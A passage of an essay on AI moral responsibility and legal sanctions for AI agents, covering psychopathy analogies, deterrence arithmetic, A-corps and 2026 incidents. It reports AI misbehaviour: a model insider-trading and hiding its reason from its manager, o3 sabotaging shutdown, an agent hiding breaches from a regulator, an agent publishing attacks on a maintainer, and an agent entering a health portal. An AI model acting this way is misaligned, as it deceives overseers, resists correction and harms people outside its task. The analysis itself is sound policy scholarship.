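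- Reactivity: in at least one possible situation, she would have a sufficient reason to act differently and would act differently for that reason.

The pattern matters because someone who saw a €100 fine as a reason to stop, but not a €200 fine, would hardly understand fines. Command R+ made a somewhat similar mistake about "excruciating" pain in the points game. The requirement that some of the reasons be moral excludes clever animals and small children, who also respond to incentives.

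Fischer and Ravizza require much less reactivity than receptivity, because they think a person who can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any. This lets them hold weak-willed people responsible. A man who knows he should stop gambling but doesn't might still stop if a casino threatened to shoot him. Alfred Mele objected with the case of an agoraphobic who would leave his house only if it were on fire. The man would run from a fire, but that doesn't show that he could have gone to his daughter's wedding next door.

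### The psychopath and the smoke alarms

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, deceit and lack of remorse. Philosophers often discuss a simplified psychopath, who calculates penalties perfectly and grasps no moral reason at all. Suppose such a man buys equipment for a care home, where the law requires smoke alarms that have passed a fire test. Untested alarms would save him €8,000, and the fine for installing them is €20,000. If the chance of an inspection is p, he obeys the law as long as

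20,000 × p > 8,000

or as long as p is above 40%. When he learns that the inspector visits only three homes in ten, he buys the untested alarms. It makes no difference to him that residents could burn to death. An AI agent in his job that obeyed the rule only because breaking it was costly would make the same choices.

In two experiments, real people with psychopathy had trouble learning from some penalties but not others. In 1957, David Lykken had them learn a sequence of lever presses in which some errors brought an electric shock. They learned the sequence, but avoided the shocks less well than other people did. In 1970, Frank Schmauk ran a similar experiment with different penalties and found that psychopathic offenders learned as well as other people when an error cost them money.

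The psychopath shows the indifference that, in Strawson's theory, we normally resent. Yet Holton, in *Free Will XI*, lists him with children and the mentally ill among the people whom the theory exempts, presumably because it makes little sense to demand goodwill from someone who cannot understand the demand. For the same reason, we should manage the AI agent rather than resent it.

The man may be responsible in some of the three senses but not in others. Buying the alarms was callous and expressed what he cares about, so the act is attributable to him. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) names Watson and Shoemaker among those who think psychopaths can be blameworthy in this sense. He is answerable up to a point, since he can explain accurately that the fine was low and the inspection unlikely, but he can't see that he gave the residents' lives too little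 weight. Watson and Shoemaker doubt that he is accountable, because he can't recognise other people's claims on him. Fischer and Ravizza would deny that he is responsible if he is blind to every moral reason, however well he responds to fines.

The AI agent does no better than the psychopath on any of these counts. It may do worse on the first, because nobody doubts that the psychopath has desires and values that his acts can express, and the agent may not. Anyone who thinks that responding to penalties makes the agent accountable has to say the same of the psychopath.

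Courts do punish psychopaths. The American Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, doesn't allow an insanity defence for an abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. In Hart's terms this is fair, because the psychopath knew the rule and the penalty and could easily have avoided the penalty. An artificial agent that knew the rule and was able to follow it would have had the same opportunity. But this kind of fairness, which also applies to a parking ticket, can justify penalising someone for what he did without justifying the condemnation that goes with punishment.

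It is also hard to tell whether someone grasps moral reasons. In 1995, James Blair asked offenders whether various acts would still be wrong if the people in charge allowed them. Most people say that hitting a child would still be wrong but talking in class would not. The psychopaths in his study did not make this distinction. But when Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told prisoners in 2012 how many of the acts on a list would be wrong even if allowed, those with high psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the rest. Perhaps they knew which acts people condemn but didn't see this as a reason against doing them.

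A language model may also be good at sorting right from wrong, so its moral opinions are weak evidence of what influences its actions. A better test would keep the penalty fixed and change the moral reason. The agent's owner could tell it that there is no chance of an inspection. In some trials the owner would say the alarms are for a care home, and in others that they are for an empty shed awaiting demolition. If the agent bought tested alarms only for the care home, something other than the fine would be influencing it. Many real AI systems might pass, since developers train them to refuse harmful requests even when no fine applies. The calculating agent would fail because the example defines it as choosing only by cost.

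### Whether a responsible agent has to feel

Suppose the agent's developers make it count each death as a cost of €10 million, and that the untested alarms would cause 0.001 extra deaths on average. The expected cost is €10,000, which is more than the €8,000 saving, so the agent now buys tested alarms even if there are no inspectors. It seems to be responding to a moral reason.

In "Moral zombies" (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. For an algorithm, which feels nothing, values are at most weighted items on a list. In her view, something that can't feel can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons. She concludes that algorithms are neither autonomous nor accountable. Sparrow thought a responsible machine would have to be able to suffer so that we could punish it, whereas Véliz thinks it would have to feel in order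 to understand what it was doing.

A health official who decides which treatments to fund may use the same kind of sum, without feeling anything for patients he will never meet. We don't usually think this stops him from acting for a moral reason. Véliz can reply that he has been ill and afraid himself, so he knows what the numbers stand for. People born unable to feel pain are a harder case for her, because they can see that it is wrong to burn someone. She would have to say that fear or grief gives them enough of an idea. That is plausible, but it shows that a person needn't have felt the particular harm. It is then less obvious why a being that knows a great deal about what harms do to people must have felt anything at all.

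The psychopath counts against the view that feeling is sufficient. He knows what pain is like and still doesn't see other people's pain as a reason. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, adds that children and people with dementia are conscious, but we often don't hold them responsible. He argues that feeling isn't necessary either, because we blame and boycott a company that dumps sewage in a river, although we know that it has no experiences of its own. But a company acts through its members, who do have experiences, and a machine has no members. Courtenage mentions Stephanie Collins's view that a company can be responsible only because its members can be aware of doing wrong.

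*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies (2025)* gives another reason for requiring feelings. It holds that there is no point in calling something responsible if other people's anger or punishment can't affect it. The chapter leaves open whether machines could ever feel. It describes a scientist replacing a person's nerve cells one by one with microchips that do the same work, and raises the question of whether it would still be nonsense to say that a robot might feel pain. The argument has the same weakness as Sparrow's, because the murderer who is indifferent to every penalty might also be unmoved by anger and would still be responsible.

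In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford thesis that Véliz co-supervised, Semler (2025) disagrees with her and argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. Semler also distinguishes agents whose acts can be wrong from agents who can be responsible for what they do. AI systems could in principle be both, but Semler argues that existing language models and reinforcement learning systems lack the mental states needed to act intentionally and have only minimal moral competence. That conclusion dates from January 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since. Greater skill alone wouldn't overturn it, however, because the simplified psychopath is also skilled.

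Semler also thinks that a moral agent without consciousness could not play every role that humans play in the moral community. Forgiveness may be an example. According to Strawson, someone who asks for forgiveness admits that others could properly resent the attitude behind his act, and disowns that attitude. An agent without feelings might do both, but it could not be sorry, and many people would find it hard to forgive someone who wasn't.

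### A taxi without goodwill

Altehenger and colleagues argue that a machine without feelings can already be blameworthy, though only in the attributability sense. They describe a taxi driver called Travis, who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't drive round him, stopping or turning back would take too long, and his passengers are deep in conversation. Nobody will find out, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal. It detects a man in the same position, reaches the same conclusion and runs him over. We would call Travis ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues think we should call Tesber ruthless too.

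They adopt a theory by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which caring about something means desiring it for its own sake. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is blameworthy for an act if the act is explained by its lacking a desire for something right or good.
2. Tesber can have desires, since it wants to maximise profit.
3. It has no desire to avoid killing people.
4. That lack explains why it ran the man over.
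5. So Tesber is blameworthy.

The second premise depends on what a desire is. Tesber has a desire if a desire is a tendency to do whatever seems likely to bring something about, or a state whose function is to cause such behaviour. On Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory, to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward, so a taxi that learns from its profits desires profit. The matter is open only if desires are dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure, because nobody knows which physical systems can feel.

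On the reward theory, a system trained with reward signals would have desires for its acts to express, even if nobody had held it responsible for anything. But the theory also has the odd implication that if the developers switched off Tesber's learning and changed nothing else, Tesber would no longer desire profit, even though it would go on running people over for profit. Anyone who argues that Tesber is blameworthy would do better to rely on one of the first two theories.

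The fourth premise is more problematic. Many things would have changed an outcome had they been present, but their absence doesn't always explain it. Crops fail because it didn't rain, not because aliens didn't bring eternal life to every creature on Earth. Altehenger and colleagues therefore require that, for an absence to explain an outcome, the missing thing could easily have been present. Tesber's programmers could easily have given it a desire not to kill, whereas a dog or a toddler could not easily have had such a desire and so is not blameworthy for lacking it.

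This seems to get the psychopath wrong. If he was born unable to care about other people, he could not easily have had the missing desire either, so the same reasoning would excuse him. A taxi that an engineer could have corrected in an afternoon would then be more blameworthy than a man who was callous by nature. The ease of the repair looks like a reason to blame the engineer. Altehenger and colleagues also argue that it wouldn't be so bad if animals and children did turn out to be blameworthy in the attributability sense. That would make the psychopath blameworthy again, but it would also weaken this kind of blame. They say it doesn't license punishment or other harsh treatment, so even if Tesber is ruthless, that alone would not make it fair to sanction it.

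Daniel Tigard argues for answerability instead. In "Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem" (2021), he proposes that engineers design some machines to recognise and respond to people's demands for answers. He argues in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (also 2021) that our practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to include such machines. A passenger could ask Tesber why it hadn't stopped, and the public would at least learn from the reply what to change.

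Whether Tesber would be answerable in Shoemaker's sense depends on whether its reply gave the reasons it had acted on. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether language models' explanations do this. They arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. People also give mistaken explanations. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and then praised its quality. People can still be answerable, because they often do know why they acted. For machines, someone would have to check the explanations against the system's internal processes.

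### Desires that somebody else chose

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that no robot can be responsible, because other agents design and build it to have the character it has. If a scientist secretly rewired a woman's brain so that she wanted to kill her neighbour, most of us would blame the scientist. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is always in the woman's position.

Courtenage imagines that X wants Z to suffer and secretly blocks every choice Y could make that would spare Z. Y may still be responsible for harming Z if he wanted to do it anyway. But if X plants the desire itself, Y isn't responsible, even though he does exactly what he wants. Courtenage holds that designing a machine plants its desires in the same way. Adding randomness to the machine's choices wouldn't free it, because its designers would also have decided where to use the randomness. Letting it rewrite its own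 code wouldn't free it either, because it would judge each revision by standards that came from the original design. The argument doesn't apply to companies, because their human members bring in wishes that nobody designed.

One reply is that many human desires also come from other people. If children can still grow into responsible adults, outside influence doesn't by itself rule out responsibility. Courtenage partly agrees. He allows that a machine with a sufficiently general design might be free enough to be responsible, just as people can live their own lives despite their educators' influence. He doesn't say how general the design would have to be.

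Present-day training may look like a design of this loose kind, because developers often don't foresee the leanings their systems acquire. But the developers' lack of control doesn't give the machine control. If a clumsy hypnotist tried to make a man love opera and accidentally made him hate dogs, the hatred would be no more the man's own than if the hypnotist had planned it. Fischer and Ravizza require a person to *make* the process behind her acts her own, by coming to see herself as a source of what happens and as a fair target for other people's reactions. Most children do this gradually as they grow up. A machine might do it too, unless its developers had installed that view of itself.

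Altehenger and colleagues reply that manipulation arguments usually concern whether someone deserves harmful blame, and they don't claim that Tesber does. Travis's history might make it unfair to sanction him, but he would be ruthless whether a terrible childhood or evil neuroscientists had made him that way.

Watson had described a real case of this sort in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987). Robert Harris murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 and afterwards ate the rest of their hamburgers. The state executed him in 1992. His father had beaten him throughout his childhood, and his mother had rejected him. Watson wrote that people who learn this are still horrified by Harris, but they also begin to see him as a victim and to wonder what they would have become in his place, so they don't know whether to resent or pity him.

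A machine's history differs from Harris's in a way that affects whether blame is fair. Nobody set out to make Harris a murderer, and no single person could have prevented it by choosing different goals for him. The care-home agent's developers chose what it would calculate, and they left the residents out. If Altehenger and colleagues are right, we can call the agent's purchase callous. But the developers could have included the residents in the calculation, and they don't need a theory of machine desires to understand why they should have.

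## Imposing sanctions on AI agents in practice

Developers choose what an AI agent calculates, but courts and regulators usually encounter the agent only after someone has deployed it. If it breaks a rule, they can act against the agent or the people who built and deployed it. Sanctioning the agent might prevent further harm even if the agent can't deserve blame, but only if the threat of a sanction changes what it does.

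### How large a fine would have to be

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *Hard AI Crime* that such threats could work. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. In *Crimes without criminals*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2025) define hard AI crime as harmful activity that no human planned or could foresee, so no human has the guilty mind that criminal law normally requires. They propose a system of deterrence separate from criminal law. It is inspired by the economic theory of crime, which holds that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the risk of a penalty. People fit this theory imperfectly, but the machine Nerantzi and Sartor have in mind, which they call *machina economica*, would include a sanction in its calculations.

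Suppose the trading agent can gain €100 by breaking a rule, and the regulator catches one breach in twenty. If the agent cares only about its average profit, and keeps the €100 even when the regulator catches it, a fine of F deters it only if

0.05 × F > 100

so the fine must exceed €2,000. A fine of €1,000 sounds severe for a breach worth €100, but it costs the agent only €50 on average and leaves it €50 ahead. If the agent has only €500, no fine will deter it. A court can't collect more than the €500, so a breach never costs the agent more than €25 on average. The regulator would have to catch more than one breach in five before the threat of losing everything was enough.

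The calculation takes four things for granted:

- The agent foresees the penalty. What counts is the chance of detection that the agent expects. If it puts this at 1%, the fine has to exceed €10,000, and if it has never heard of the fine, the amount makes no difference.
- The penalty blocks one of its goals. An agent that pursues only a high trading profit will ignore a fine that its operator pays from another account.
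- The agent lasts long enough to bear the penalty. If there is an even chance that the operator will have replaced it by the time the fine is due, the €2,000 threshold doubles to €4,000.
- The regulator can identify it. If half of the remaining fines then fall on the wrong agent, the threshold doubles again, to €8,000.

*Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that courts can rely on most people not wanting to go to jail. But a robot, they argued, will be deterred only to the extent that its algorithms include sanctions when calculating risk and reward.

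Raising the fine can also make hiding a breach worthwhile. With a fine of €3,000, an open breach costs €150 on average and brings in €100, so the agent refrains. But suppose it can spend €20 on hiding the breach, which cuts the chance of detection from 5% to 1%. The breach then costs €20 plus an average of €30 in fines, and the agent is €50 ahead again.

### Experiments with simulated penalties

Language models respond to the risk of being caught, at least in simulations. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 play a stock trader under pressure to improve its results. A colleague gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 often traded on the tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid its reason from its manager. It traded on the tip less often when the researchers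 described a higher risk of being caught.

Letting language models punish one another doesn't reliably make them cooperate. In "Corrupted by Reasoning" (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a game in which each player could keep its money or pay into a common pot that benefited everyone. Each model could join either a group whose members could pay to punish one another or a group without sanctions. Some conventional models reached and sustained a high level of contributions. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, tended to cooperate less and take advantage of others' contributions.

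A 2026 experiment on an approach called "Institutional AI" tested sanctions imposed from above. Language models ran competing firms in a simulated market, where they could collude to keep profits high. One regime had no rules against collusion, and another added a written ban to the models' prompts. In a third, a program monitored the firms and applied the penalties set out in a published list of violations. Severe collusion occurred in 45 of the 90 runs without regulation and in 5 of the 90 with sanctions. The written ban alone made no reliable difference.

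The failure of the ban suggests that the models needed more than knowledge of the rule. But the third regime also monitored the firms continuously and offered offenders a way back to good standing, so the penalties may not account for all of its effect. Real agents may not meet any of the four conditions, which the simulation met by design, since each firm could read the penalties, had profits to lose, remained in the market and could not disguise its identity.

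### Giving an agent something to lose

Noam Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that an AI agent doesn't by default place an explicit value on its own money, freedom or reputation, so it is unclear how fines, imprisonment or loss of reputation could deter it. Developers could try to build in such concerns, but Kolt warns that this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money might put it before its client's interests. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown, which is one of the main ways to stop it from doing harm.

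A developer can reduce this conflict by making the agent avoid penalties only because they set back its existing task. The trading agent would then avoid fines because they reduce its client's profit. But it would have no reason to report a breach nobody had noticed, since reporting it would reduce that profit too.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that designers may be reluctant to make an agent sensitive to sanctions if this means giving up profitable opportunities, and that it may become impossible to sanction agents more capable than people by disabling or destroying them. Even if neither problem arises, agents' motives may be so unlike those of people and companies that the threat of sanctions has no effect.

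As an alternative, *Superintelligence and Law* discusses an agent that takes an internal point of view towards the law, accepting legal rules as the purchasing agent might accept the rule about second signatures. Such an agent would tend to obey without sanctions. It might also obey differently, avoiding trades that achieve a forbidden effect without matching the wording of the ban. An agent that cares only about fines has reason to look for such trades.

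A fine can even weaken people's internal point of view. In 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that after some day-care centres in Israel began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. One explanation is that the parents had felt obliged not to keep the teachers waiting, and now felt that they were paying for the extra time. The *machina economica* treats every fine as a price from the start, so it has no sense of obligation that a fine could weaken. If developers do succeed in training agents to respect rules, though, it would be worth testing whether setting a penalty for each violation makes those agents respect the rules less.

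### Which AI did it

If one copy of a model manipulates a market, a court could direct its sanction at several different things:

| Target | Possible sanction | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The running copy | Stop it | The operator can start an identical copy within seconds |
| Its memory | Erase it | The model's tendency to manipulate markets remains, and the agent forgets any lesson it has learned |
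| The model | Retrain or withdraw it | The sanction reaches every other copy |
| The operator | Fine the person or company | The agent may never learn of the fine |

*How to Count AIs* explains the difficulty with a story about identical twins. The same twin always gets the blame, whichever of them does wrong. If the other cares only about herself, she has no reason to behave. If instead each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, the innocent twin will confess to her sister's offences, or hand over her own money so that no court can seize it. Only a penalty on both will then deter them. Courts therefore have to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. With AI systems, they must likewise find out which copies share goals, and the copies may have good reason to conceal this.

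A sanction on the whole model reaches the guilty copy, but also copies that did nothing wrong. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model are trading, and one manipulates the market. Retraining the model makes sense as a repair, just as a car maker recalls every car of a type after the brakes fail on one, but it is much harder to defend as a punishment. We don't punish people for what they would have done, so we can't justify punishing the other 9,999 copies on the grounds that they have the same parameters and would have done the same in the same position. Copies with different instructions and memories might not have done it anyway. If the copies feel nothing, the unfairness falls on their users, who may lose a reliable agent because of what somebody else's agent did.

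There is a little evidence on whether models care about their copies. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 early trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after being told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. *How to Count AIs* takes this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the added information also made the situation more dramatic, and a model that imitates human stories might resist shutdown more often in a dramatic scene without caring about itself or its copies.

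Copying also makes it easy to escape a penalty. People can't easily change their fingerprints or their friends, but an agent can clone itself and get new credentials, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* notes. A dishonest trader does something similar by closing an indebted company and opening a "phoenix" company the next day. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook likewise objects that a new instance can replace an agent punished under a particular ID, and he concludes that criminal liability should fall on people.

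### Companies run by AI

In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose to solve the problem of identity with a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Its owners would be people, who would by law be named in a public register, but AI systems would run it. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. It would act through a secret digital key held by its managing AI. The manager could issue weaker keys to other AIs, such as one for purchases up to $100, and anyone dealing with those AIs could check their keys against the register. Whatever an AI did with a valid key would count as the company's act, so the company could not plead that a subordinate had exceeded its orders.

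Courts wouldn't have to work out how many agents an A-corp contained. If twenty trading copies each hold €500 of their own, a regulator that catches one can collect only €500 of a €2,500 fine. If a single A-corp holds the combined €10,000, a court can collect the full €2,500. The average cost of a breach is then €125, more than the €100 gain.

Arbel and his co-authors expect the company's internal order to develop on its own. An agent needs money and computing power to do almost anything, so if a manager gave the main key to an AI with different goals, that AI would soon spend the company's money on them. The manager would therefore share the key only with AIs it trusted and give the rest narrow permissions, just as a founder chooses partners carefully but can hire a stock clerk who doesn't share the founder's vision. Managers would sometimes misjudge other AIs, but companies that made this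 mistake would run out of money and disappear. In the long run, each surviving company would act as one agent with coherent goals, and so respond sensibly to fines.

The proposal is ingenious and would make it much easier to find somebody to sue. But the argument from survival shows only that A-corps will become coherent, not law-abiding. If the fine is €1,000 and the regulator catches one breach in twenty, the average fine per breach is €50, so an A-corp profits on average from any breach that earns it more than that. Competition would then favour A-corps that commit such breaches, and better organised ones would commit them more reliably. Selection improves behaviour only if the law has already made misconduct unprofitable. It also works by bankrupting the A-corps that fail, and some of them will injure people first.

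It is also unclear whether the threat of a fine depends on the owner's loss or the AI's. If the human owner takes out the profits each month, the A-corp may again have only €500 when the fine arrives. According to the proposal, an owner could pay out all the assets as dividends and wind the company up, but might also let the AIs spend some of the profit on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Without such a salary, the managing AI loses from a fine only to the extent that it needs the company's money for its task.

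The proposal would also give the owners limited liability, so that they normally risk only what they have invested. Courts could still hold them personally liable if they gave the company too little capital, used it for fraud or ordered the offence themselves. Otherwise, owners could keep earlier profits from an agent even if its debts later exceeded the company's assets. One reason given for the limit is that it would encourage people to register their agents. It would be tightened if experience showed that it protected owners too much.

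### Money set aside in advance

Joel Leibo and colleagues suggest a simpler device in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. In ancient Rome, a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with. The owner was liable for the slave's dealings only up to the value of the fund. The law could similarly require an AI agent to have a "digital peculium", either money in escrow or an insurance policy, to pay for any damage. An escrow account keeps the money out of the owner's reach, so he can't empty the company before a court collects.

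The size of the trading agent's account matters as much as the size of the fine. An account of €500 would cover small losses but wouldn't deter the agent, which must stand to lose more than €2,000. If the agent could gain €100,000 from a breach, the account would have to hold more than €2 million. Few owners would tie up that much money for an agent that would probably never misbehave. Insurance is cheaper, but if the insurer pays the whole fine, neither the agent nor its owner loses anything at the time. The insurer could restore some pressure on the owner by raising the premium or demanding an audit.

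Leibo and colleagues also discuss withdrawing an agent's registration, much as medieval courts withdrew the law's protection from outlaws. Other businesses would have to refuse to deal with the agent or face sanctions themselves. This would work even on an agent that had no money and feared nothing, because it would prevent the agent from trading. To stop it from returning under another name, registrars could record which agent created which and put new agents with the same origin on probation. Punishing an agent's descendants again raises the problem of innocent copies, though probation is much milder than deletion.

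### When the consequence comes too late

In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), a group of lawyers and engineers led by Natasha Blycha doubts that a fine imposed afterwards affects an AI agent at all. They describe how people learn what the law demands. A driver who gets a speeding ticket feels the loss, remembers it and slows down, and she also learns from other people's tickets. A small child can't do all of this alone, but a parent corrects each act. When one of today's AI agents breaks the law, the fine falls on a responsible person weeks or years later, while the agent goes on acting faster than anyone can supervise it. The agent may have learned the text of the statute, but no mechanism feeds the penalty back to it.

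Blycha and colleagues claim only that nobody has demonstrated an effect. They treat it as an open question whether agents would adjust to consequences that reached them directly. Deterrence also doesn't always require a past penalty. Most people who never evade tax have never been fined for it. If the trading agent reads before each trade that a breach costs €3,000, it may comply from its first day, as the models in the market simulation may have done. A past fine adds evidence that the regulator will enforce the rule, but, like the debits from the wallet, it makes no difference to the agent unless somebody tells the agent about it. A court that fines an operator could order the operator to do this, but the court would then have to check whether it affected the agent's behaviour.

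Blycha and colleagues prefer to check acts before they happen. Their system would register every agent along with the contracts, policies and laws that govern it, written in a form that a machine can apply. Before an agent did anything important, a program would allow the act, forbid it, or refer it to a person or another authority. This is prevention, which Zając distinguished from deterrence in the case of his robot, and it doesn't require the agent to fear or want anything. It suits rules with clear tests, such as a spending limit. Checking trades one at a time would often miss market manipulation, which may depend on a pattern across hundreds of trades that are each innocent on their own. The system also couldn't directly control an unregistered copy of an agent on a private computer, although registered businesses could refuse to deal with it.

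### The comparison with companies

The law already fines companies, which have no feelings of their own. *How to Count AIs* cites lawyers' old complaint that a corporation had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked", but corporate liability has proved useful for hundreds of years. One might conclude that an AI agent can also be liable without a mind.

In "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" (1992), Lawrence Solum imagined an AI acting as a trustee, someone who manages property for another's benefit. One objection was that a trustee must be able to make good the losses it causes. Solum replied that the AI could be insured. Insurance would compensate a beneficiary who lost money, so legal personhood need not wait for a theory of machine consciousness. But Solum's reply gives much weaker support to the claim that the threat of liability would make the AI a more careful trustee.

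When a company is fined, shareholders lose money and directors may lose their jobs, so they change the company's policy. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues against the analogy between companies and AI agents on this ground, because every act of a company passes through people who can learn from a penalty. An AI agent contains no such people. An A-corp has human owners outside it, who might respond to a fine by replacing the managing AI, but that would be ordinary corporate deterrence, with the AI treated like a machine the company scraps.

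Moral responsibility requires more than being open to sanction. In 2019, Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez asked whether corporate responsibility is relevant to the responsibility of AI. Velasquez had long denied that companies are morally responsible for anything, arguing that their members carry out every corporate act and bear the responsibility for it. If he is right, the analogy between companies and AI agents can't support machine responsibility, because companies aren't morally responsible either. The analogy also fails if companies are responsible as groups of people who deliberate together, since an AI agent isn't such a group. It works only if a company is responsible because of how it makes decisions, whatever its parts are made of. Anyone who holds that view would still have to show that the AI agent makes decisions in the relevant way, and a court's ability to fine both wouldn't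 show that.

### The law as it stands

No legal system has yet made an AI system a legal person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised legal personality for AI as a radical option that might one day fill gaps in liability, but did not recommend it. In the United States, Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting personhood to AI, animals or inanimate objects.

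These bans may not rule out A-corps. Since 2021, Wyoming has let organisations that run largely on software register as limited liability companies. The legal person is the organisation, not the software, and the same could be true of an A-corp. A state could therefore refuse personhood to every AI system and still allow a company that an AI system manages from day to day.

Courts and regulators have mostly treated companies, rather than their AI systems, as responsible. When an airline's chatbot misled a customer about a fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held the airline liable. The chair of the US Federal Trade Commission takes the view that AI agents are tools, which implies that a firm deceives its customers when its agent does. *Law at the Speed of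 AI* reports that California sued the OpenAI Foundation in November 2026 over the alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

Calling an AI agent a tool makes it clear whom to sue, but an agent, unlike a tool, can act in ways its user did not direct. A proposal from Harvard instead takes the law of dogs as its model. Under the traditional common-law rule, an owner who knows that his dog is dangerous is liable for the harm it does, however carefully he guards it. Many American states no longer require the victim to prove that the owner knew. A court can also order the dog destroyed. The law can therefore recognise that a dog has tendencies of its own, and remove a dangerous one, without blaming the dog or excusing its owner. For AI, the law would need to treat misconduct by one copy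 of a model as notice to everyone who uses that model, because it suggests that every copy may be dangerous, whereas a bite normally shows only that one dog is.

The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law describes a project that also places AI agents between persons and things. It compares them with children, who may break the law on purpose and still not be culpable. Unlike a child, an agent can be built with a deterrence formula that makes it weigh the penalties the law prescribes. The project would reserve punishment for people who fail to build such a mechanism into their agents or who delegate to them carelessly. The threat of punishment gives developers a reason to make their agents deterrable, which partly addresses the concern that they would prefer not to.

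Sanctions on machines could also weaken sanctions on people. Schmitz and Bryson feared that officials would hide behind an AI system, and limited liability could let owners do so without lying. If an owner puts €500 into an A-corp and a court fines it €2,500, the owner loses only €500. If the court had fined him directly, he would have lost €2,500. Here the sanction on the agent replaces most of the sanction on its owner. But the law can sanction both, as when it holds an employee liable for an assault and the employer liable for hiring him carelessly. Arbel and his co-authors likewise want liability for agents to add to the liability of the people behind them. Whether it does will depend on details such as how much capital owners must provide.

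### Two incidents in 2026

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used graph-drawing library that volunteers maintain. One of the volunteers, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change because the project wanted human contributors for that kind of task. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology.

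A useful sanction for the agent is hard to find. It had no salary to lose. The site that hosted the code could close the agent's account, but the operator could open another. Any loss of reputation would attach to the name MJ Rathbun, which the operator could change in a minute. The agent's apology, like Copilot's to the user who had lost $130, gave Shambaugh no assurance that the agent would do better with the next maintainer. At first he lacked the name of the person who had started the agent and could stop it. A registration rule that tied each agent to a person would have helped him more than any penalty on the agent.

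The operator's share of the blame would depend on what he had told the agent to do and how closely he had watched it. If he had told it to attack anyone who refused its code, he would clearly be to blame. If he had only told it to contribute to open-source projects, he might not have foreseen the post. But he would still have been the only person able to read its instructions, change them, or switch it off before it wrote another.

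In the other incident, the agent's maker was known. An OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and a company officer answered for it to the Australian parliament. Members of parliament might have learned more from the agent's logs than from the officer about how it got in, but they could ask the officer why the company had given the agent so much freedom and what it would change. The company could then change its safeguards, pay compensation and face further questions if it broke its word. The agent could have answered the same questions fluently, but it had no authority to carry out anything it promised.
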